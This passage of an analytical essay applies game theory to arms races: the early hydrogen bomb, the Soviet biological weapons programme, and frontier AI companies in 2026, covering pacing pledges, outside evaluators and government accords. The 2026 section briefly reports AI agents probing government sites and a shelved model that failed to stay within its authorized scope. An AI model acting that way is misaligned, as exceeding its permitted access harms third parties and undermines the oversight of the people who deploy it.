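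The offer would also have required more of the United States in 1952 than in 1949, when neither side had a working design. The State Department minutes suggest that some American officials would have preferred a lead over the Soviet Union to an agreement on mutual restraint. Robert Tufts, of the planning staff, remarked that both nations wanted a preponderance of power and not a balance. The minutes also record a worry that if the Soviet Union did something concrete to reduce tensions, the free world might neglect its armaments. Private remarks like these are better evidence of preferences than the surveys of politicians from later in the Cold War. In June 1954, after Bravo, the National Security Council decided against a moratorium on tests.

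The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952) records that the panel decided to seek Bundy as its executive secretary on the same day that Bush made his suggestion. Bundy took the job, so his essay thirty years later judges an idea he had helped to examine at the time. He argues only that the government should have explored a ban, and does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one or that it would have lasted.

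### What Stalin would have done

In a 1989 article, the historian Barton Bernstein examined the 1952 proposal and asked in the subtitle whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. If it was, there were two equilibria, and the two governments ended up in the riskier one. Bundy notes that neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist whose ideas were the basis of the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, thought there had been no such opportunity. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation of the bomb as either "a clever feint" or "the manifestation of stupidity", and would have gone ahead in both cases. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he also dismissed an agreement like the one Fermi and Rabi had suggested.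 If he was right, Stalin preferred having the bomb alone to mutual restraint, so the game was a prisoner's dilemma for at least one side, and trusting the Soviet Union would have been a mistake.

Sakharov had first-hand knowledge of the Soviet programme, but he was a young physicist and did not advise Stalin. He also judged the question decades later, when he had his own view of the American dispute. In *Sakharov in His Own Words* (1990), a review of his memoirs, Eisenhower and Sagdeev find that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's leading scientific advocate, than to Oppenheimer.

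The remark about feints and stupidity is also strongest as an argument against unilateral restraint. Under a ban with detectable tests, a Soviet test would have restarted the American programme, so Stalin would have had to weigh mutual restraint against a lead that might last only months. As in Fudenberg and Koh's race between AI firms, the threat of a response could have made restraint an equilibrium. Whether it would have done so depends on how much Stalin valued a short lead and whether he believed the Americans were really holding back.

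Sakharov's memoirs also weaken the argument that the United States had to hurry. *Sakharov's H-bomb* uses them to support the longer estimate of the Soviet lag. Even if Stalin had been certain to break an agreement, the Americans would probably have had time to find out and respond.

Soviet decrees show that the programme reacted to American moves. The committee in charge discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's order, and the Soviet government issued its own order within the month. After Mike, Beria demanded every effort to finish the bomb.

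But the Soviet programme predated Truman's order. Theorists had been studying the problem since 1946, and Sakharov and his teacher, Igor Tamm, joined the work in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. American restraint would also not have removed every Soviet motive. In July 1950, scientists at the Soviet weapons laboratory concluded that a very large fission bomb could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because a hydrogen bomb would show that they had harnessed fusion energy.

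These documents cannot show whether the two countries were playing an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since a Soviet programme that sped up after American advances is consistent with both. They leave open whether Stalin would have held back if he had been confident that the United States would do the same. A record of him discussing that possibility would be the most useful evidence, but nobody made him an offer, so he may never have had to consider it. The Soviet Union accepted an atmospheric test ban without inspections in 1963, but by then it had different leaders and both countries already had hydrogen bombs.

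The United States would have given up little by making the offer in early 1950. Theoretical work could have continued during the talks, and there was no test to postpone. Stalin might have prolonged the negotiations while his own scientists caught up, but a deadline would have limited that danger, and Truman would have learned more from a refusal than from the nods he got when he asked what the Russians could do.

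## Biological weapons after the 1972 ban

In April 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. They had negotiated no such ban on the hydrogen bomb before each of them tested one. The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own and kept it going for another twenty years.

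### A renunciation that asked for nothing in return

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird requested an immediate review of American chemical and biological weapons, according to declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme. He told the public that such weapons had massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes another reason, that the weapons "lacked military usefulness". The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

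Unlike Nixon's policy on biological weapons, his policy on chemical weapons depended on what rivals did. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which set out both policies, he kept a chemical arsenal to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

American restraint did not depend on the treaty either. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, before the Convention took effect in 1975. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty but did not restart the American programme. A player in an assurance game takes the risk once it believes its rival has. The American government believed this of the Soviet Union for about a decade and still held back, so restraint seems to have been its better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

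If one of two players always does best to hold back, the race has only one equilibrium, in which that player holds back and the rival makes its best reply. The risk gap is therefore zero, and the outcome depends on whether the rival prefers to arm against an unarmed opponent. If the Soviet Union preferred to be unarmed too, mutual restraint was the only equilibrium, and only a mistake about American conduct could have led it to arm. If it preferred to be the only side with the weapons, no reassurance would have stopped it from arming. Arming could not spread through mutual doubt, as it does in Baliga and Sjöström's model, because Soviet weapons did not lead the United States to arm.

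### A treaty that neither side could check

An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union interpreted the protocol as a promise not to use them first, and pursued an offensive programme.

Britain proposed the wider ban. Its draft prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The final text lets countries keep dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

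Instruments abroad can detect a nuclear test, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons may look much like one that grows it for vaccines. The United States also had less reason than usual to insist on inspections. It had decided to disarm anyway, so evidence of Soviet cheating would not have changed its policy. But inspections might have changed Soviet policy by making cheating harder to hide and showing Soviet officials that the American laboratories had closed.

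### The Soviet expansion

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. A secret decree that year created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology organisation but took orders from the military's General Staff. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then new, to make germs deadlier, hardier and resistant to antibiotics. Officials classified the work more tightly than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

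By Leitenberg's count, Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 facilities and had tested 13 agents by 1990. Seven or eight plants, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were ready to start production if a major war seemed likely.

American intelligence agencies learned little about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the programme, found American intelligence from the 1970s meagre and often of doubtful value. The two researchers learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records.

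### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Soviet officials had once been right that the United States had a biological weapons programme. A top-secret decree of August 1967 reportedly reviewed American work on chemical and biological weapons and called for matching Soviet preparations. The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff found the decree listed in an archive index but could not obtain it. It is harder to establish whether Soviet officials still believed in the American programme after 1969.

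All the former Soviet weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked had been told at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. One Soviet theory was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which a tour of a closed laboratory could not have disproved.

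The briefings show what the scientists heard, which may differ from what Soviet leaders thought. Zilinskas believes senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme had ended, but may not have passed this on.

American agencies also gave Soviet officials false grounds for suspicion. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The messages stopped by mid-year, a few months before Soviet leaders approved the expansion.

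It is unclear how much the American deception affected the Soviet programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes their view that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme. But in 2014, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

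He based this on interviews with scientists and former officials, and noted that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 contain no mention of the deception. Those documents begin about fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. The two conclusions are also compatible, since the deception could have expanded the anthrax work without causing the treaty violation.

Other evidence suggests that the Soviet government did not need an American threat to want these weapons. Its programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. Soviet intelligence also seems to have found no site of secret American work between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet programme continued throughout.

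### Motives that did not depend on the Americans

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Until 1964, Soviet leaders had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose theories drove modern genetics out of most Soviet laboratories. Ovchinnikov could raise money for genetic engineering more easily by presenting it as a source of weapons. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal, though most of the former scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the weapons programme's most influential supporter.

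General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme, needed a new argument for it because some defence officials thought it had achieved little and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had hidden their programme instead of ending it. If so, some of the people best placed to correct this false belief had the most to gain from it, so greater American openness might not have helped.

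The military value of the weapons is less clear. Zilinskas describes how Soviet forces might have used them against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, and many former scientists told him that the target was China. But Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The weapons could not deter anyone, because the Soviet government had to deny having them. Their main advantage would have been surprise against a country without suitable vaccines or drugs. The treaty may even have made a secret arsenal more attractive by making rivals less wary.

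Soviet leaders also had little reason to fear detection. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision. Invented payoffs show how secrecy could matter more than Soviet beliefs about the Americans. Suppose the Soviet government valued mutual restraint at 10, mutual arming at 4, and being the only side unarmed at 1. Arming alone would be worth 12 if the weapons stayed secret, but 5 if they were discovered and damaged its trade and other agreements with the West.

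| Chance of exposure | Value of arming alone | Required confidence in American restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 | No level is enough |
| 30% | 9.9 | 97% |
| 50% | 8.5 | 67% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 38% |

With a 10% chance of exposure, the Soviet Union would arm even if it were certain that the United States had disarmed. Inspections would have raised the chance of exposure, so Soviet officials would have needed less confidence that the United States had disarmed before choosing to disarm themselves. Inspections would also have given them better grounds for that confidence.

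The Soviet documents on the decision remain classified, so nobody can be sure which motive was decisive. But the programme began before any rival had one, and it outlasted Gorbachev's agreements with the West on nuclear and conventional arms. This suggests that the Soviet government wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and that reassurance would not have stopped it.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

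The Soviet population bore some of the danger of this choice. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax production plant.

The Soviet government blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) refuted this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* by working out where the victims had been. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used autopsy notes, gravestones, interviews with families, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

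Investigators mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the week of 2 April. Sixty were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended a course for army reservists inside the zone, starting on 2 April. From that day until the first recorded illnesses, the wind blew along the zone only on 2 April.

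Meselson and colleagues identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They excluded three people on the compensation list because re-examination of their tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. Soviet doctors had already reported 64 deaths, so the official account was far more misleading about the cause than the toll.

Even this accident did not give outsiders clear proof of a breach. In October 1979, the CIA had too little evidence to blame the rumoured deaths on illegal weapons. Within about a year, its analysts considered the case circumstantial but "compelling". The CIA asked Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He was sceptical, and still found the Soviet explanation plausible in 1988. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993.

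The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson estimated it at a gram or less, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the treaty allows. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the harm stayed close to its source. The accident resembled the setbacks in the AI race experiment in this way, since those affected only the player who took the risk. But Soviet scientists also made weapons from smallpox, which is contagious. In the early 1970s, the virus escaped during an open-air test at the Aral Sea and caused an outbreak in the port of Aralsk. A larger outbreak could have crossed borders, and the United States could not remove that danger by giving up its own weapons.

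The deaths in Sverdlovsk did not end the programme. Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the production facilities scrapped, but that the work had moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal.

### Disclosure and inspections

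In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's main institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. As early as 1986, Soviet officials had discussed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else, which would have left them able to make more.

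American and British specialists visited several Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured former American weapons sites that December. Alibek, a member of the Soviet team, later wrote that the tour convinced him the American programme had ended. The treaty had never provided such evidence, and the tour took place only weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

In February 1992, Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits. Russian negotiators stalled over the details from 1993 to 1996, when the talks ended without the other two countries gaining access to the military facilities.

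Western governments had more success when they offered money. American and European programmes helped convert the facilities of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work, which gave outsiders enough access to confirm the change. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again denied that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the military institutes were as secret as in Soviet times.

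## Frontier AI companies and governments in 2026

The race to build the most capable AI systems leaves a more public record than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which historians learned about mostly after it had ended. The leading AI companies publish their safety policies, and their chief executives argue openly about how fast to go. In 2026 several of them said that AI development should slow down, and some paused parts of their own work, but they didn't agree on a common pace. This could be because they failed to coordinate on a safer equilibrium, because no such equilibrium existed, or because they only claimed to want one.

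### The dispute over which game it is

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes two writers who think rivals cannot agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "extremely unstable". A country a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be tempted to break an agreement and would fear the other was about to.

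The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the temptation to race while a rival holds back were strong enough. If fear of the rival racing were the only reason to race, it would be an assurance game in which each side holds back only when highly confident that the other will too.

The second writer, Hunter Ash, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but he thinks that building a superintelligence is the same as using it, so a country that had held back could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is well above 50%.

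An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which the United States and China both know that the technology is unsafe, but each would launch it anyway for fear of coming second. The article treats defeat as guaranteed for a country that stops, but this is true only if its rival continues. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that mutual racing is an equilibrium, but it leaves open whether mutual restraint is one too.

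The essay's reply is a simple model in which two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its AI with probability *q*, and then everyone loses *D*. Otherwise, the builder gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the probability of disaster, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if this payoff is at most 0, which requires *q* to be at least *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold is 10%. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if *W* and *D* were equal.

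The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, even if it exceeds the gain from winning. The essay correctly concludes that fear of losing cannot turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't calculate how much that fear raises the required confidence. The table gives the required confidence when a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Losing is as bad as winning is good in the third column (an enmity of 0.2) and five times as bad in the last (an enmity of 0.6).

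| Chance of losing control | Risk gap | Required confidence, enmity 0.2 | Required confidence, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 points | No safer equilibrium | No safer equilibrium |
| 15% | 15 points | 63% | 84% |
| 20% | 20 points | 44% | 71% |
| 30% | 30 points | 26% | 51% |
| 50% | 50 points | 11% | 27% |

Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that an agreement would be fragile, even if the essay is right about the game. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the risk from AI at 10% or more. At exactly 10%, with these payoffs, a side would need to be certain of its rival's restraint. A reader commented that decision-makers who expect superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning much more, which would raise the threshold.

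Mutual racing is an equilibrium in this model whenever *q* is below 100%. This follows from the assumption that whoever builds the first superintelligence can stop all others, so holding back while the other side builds makes nobody safer. In a reply to a comment, the author accepts that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, mutual restraint might be the only equilibrium when the risk is high.

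The model also compares building with not building at all, whereas most proposals from AI companies in 2026 were to build more slowly. Suppose that racing carries a 20% risk, enmity is 0.2, and two sides that both slow down have equal chances of winning. If a side that broke away would be sure to win, mutual slowing is an equilibrium only if it cuts the risk to about 11% or less. If breaking away raised its chance of winning only from 50% to 75%, a cut to 15% would be enough. Whether mutual slowing is an equilibrium therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk and how much a side could improve its chance of winning by breaking away.

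Writers disagree about the second of these as well. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line unless the leader is willing to conquer a peaceful competitor. If so, a lead of a few months is worth far less than Aschenbrenner thinks, and a slowdown is easier to sustain.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That commitment applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did. In February 2026, the company replaced it with one that depends partly on what other developers do.

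Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its changes from the previous version to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone.

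Anthropic makes some commitments that apply where it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". A player in an assurance game behaves this way, although the policy's main text doesn't specify how confident the company would have to be. Version 3.4 of the policy, dated July, still lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Conditional promises alone cannot bring about the safer equilibrium. If every company promised to hold back if the others did, they could all keep that promise whether they all held back or all raced. The outcome would depend on whether any company moved first and whether the others could see it.

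Rivals could also reasonably conclude from the change that any voluntary pledge, including a conditional one, lasts only as long as the company that made it finds it worthwhile. Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it gave up the unconditional pledge before competition had tested it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

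On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories asked for tools to slow development if it ever became necessary.

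Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the signatories accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone. But players in an assurance game can't risk that either if they expect their rivals to race. Distinguishing an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma requires knowing whether a company would still race if it were sure that the others had slowed down, which the statement doesn't address.

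Signing also required very little of the companies, since none of them promised to slow down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters the next day that pacing was in everyone's interest. Aumann's argument implies that he would have had reason to say this whether or not he meant to slow down.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would have the least effect on how fast it could develop AI.

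Altman agreed that pacing was needed and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company restraining itself and another following. It resembles a stag hunt in which the hunters move in turn, except that OpenAI was matching a commitment to openness, which a company can keep while still racing.

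### Pauses that did not wait for rivals

Other restraint in 2026 didn't depend on what rivals did. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after a security incident, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

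OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Anthropic had by then paused some of its own riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In Polborn's model, the least careful player sets the danger for everyone, so a company has no reason to be more careful than its least careful rival, yet these companies sometimes were. A likely explanation is that the company responsible for a security incident bears part of the harm, since it may lose customers and face investigations or lawsuits. Similarly, a setback in the AI race experiment wiped out only the earnings of the player who suffered it. When a company bears some of the risk itself, it benefits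 from some caution whatever its rivals do, even if it doesn't trust them.

A company may pause after an incident because it can't safely continue its own work, and resume as soon as it can. Such a pause is poor evidence about whether the company would give up a lead to reduce a danger that its rivals were also creating, which would require trusting those rivals.

The pause Amodei announced on 30 November comes closer to answering it. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he said no incident had caused the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 additional people into safety work, including some who led its capabilities work.

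Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". According to the article, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, so it was a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. But the sacrifice would be smaller if Anthropic needed the time for security work anyway, and Amodei presents the steps as experiments that the company can end.

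Anthropic also imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

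The difference between those two periods is the closest thing on record to a measurement of how much a company's restraint depends on its rivals. Anthropic accepts two weeks of delay while its rivals accept none, and says it would accept four to six times as much if they had to do the same. The comparison is rough, since the company says its own period may grow and a legislative proposal may include room for bargaining. It still suggests that some restraint is worthwhile whatever rivals do, and that more would be worthwhile if they joined in.

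A delay can influence rivals only if they know about it. Pretraining was due to start in November, and Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's caution with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. But all four came before the announcement, so they are not evidence of how Google responds to restraint it knows about.

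Outsiders can most easily see whether a company releases a model. Musk said after Amodei's September essay that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies held back only their releases, the race would appear to slow while their research continued. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, and OpenAI had shelved its own. Such pauses can protect the public from misuse, but they leave rivals with less information about how far ahead a company is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain the longer capabilities stay hidden.

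### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could give rivals better evidence than releases do. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

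The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It also says that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to what the embedded team learns.

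These limits may suit a race better than complete openness would. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that companies can sustain restraint if each quickly sees when the other stops. An evaluator who confirmed that a company had delayed a training run, without revealing how good its models were, would give rivals information that supports restraint without disclosing capabilities that could make the race more dangerous.

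However, rivals learn much less from this arrangement than the superpowers learned from a test explosion. A company chooses its own evaluators and agrees terms with them, so it could turn away a demanding one. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval before they publish anything.

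In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access was excellent but that neither company had fully kept it. He thinks the main reason is that they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, competition is obstructing a measure meant to make competition safer.

Evaluators also can't tell a company anything about a rival that hasn't let them in. Anthropic's openness to evaluators can reassure OpenAI, but it gives Anthropic no reason to trust Google or Meta. And if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, companies would learn from accurate reports only that everyone is racing.

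### Companies that may not join

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He therefore supported companies being cautious for their own reasons, but was doubtful about caution that depends on an agreement.

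If one such company thought the riskier option was safe enough to be worth taking alone, Polborn's result about the keenest player would apply, and the others' caution couldn't keep the risk down. Amodei accepts that a single company could endanger the public by refusing to comply, and gives this as a reason to make the rules compulsory.

Even if no company openly refuses to hold back, trust is harder when there are more companies. Suppose five are racing, and each should hold back only if it is at least 70% confident that all four rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, a company needs to be about 91% confident in each of them. American companies are so close together in the race that one that kept going could probably overtake the rest within months. A company much further behind would threaten a short pause less.

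A company's position in the race also affects what it gains from an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. A leader might well prefer everyone to slow down because that would preserve its lead, while a company behind it would have less to gain. Freedom Bunker reports a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks leading companies would write the rules to keep others out.

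The proposal could still be useful if it were self-interested, because it doesn't matter why each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. But if restraint mostly benefits the leader, the others will need another reason to accept it, such as a greater fear of disaster or a penalty for refusing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes another way to get rivals to follow, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

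If being careful attracts better staff and more customers, a careful company loses less when its rivals race, so it can choose caution with less confidence that they will do the same. Amodei's only evidence for this benefit is his own experience, and he accepts that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. The rewards have not been large enough for Anthropic to follow, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

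A law would rely less on the companies' goodwill. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company, as well as the waiting period. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed a set level of capability if its safety hadn't improved to match. Diario TI notes that he doesn't propose particular levels.

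Support for such a law doesn't show which game the companies are in, since players in either game may want enforcement. It would be more informative to see how a company acts when it has good evidence that the others have slowed down, but no company has had such evidence yet.

Some critics think the proposed law would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk reports would constrain a company that aimed only to satisfy the letter of the law. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a law has a better chance in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto it.

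### Governments in a race of their own

The American government had shown little interest in slowing the companies down. In late September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with four layers of oversight. Companies are to run technical controls on their models, have an internal team check them, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

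Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no single auditor and no common method of testing, so two companies could both comply while their outside evaluators looked for different things. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. It therefore covers precautions that can benefit a company whatever its rivals do, but not those that require coordination. The companies will meet regularly to work out common standards, which may be the accord's most promising provision for a later agreement.

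Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult without the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wants companies to begin setting voluntary standards while they wait for legislation.

Governments are also players in a second race, between the United States and China, with different stakes and leads. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and warns of an "authoritarian triumph" if they don't. Someone who takes this view could regard a Chinese victory as far worse than another American company's, so enmity is probably higher between the two countries than between most of the companies.

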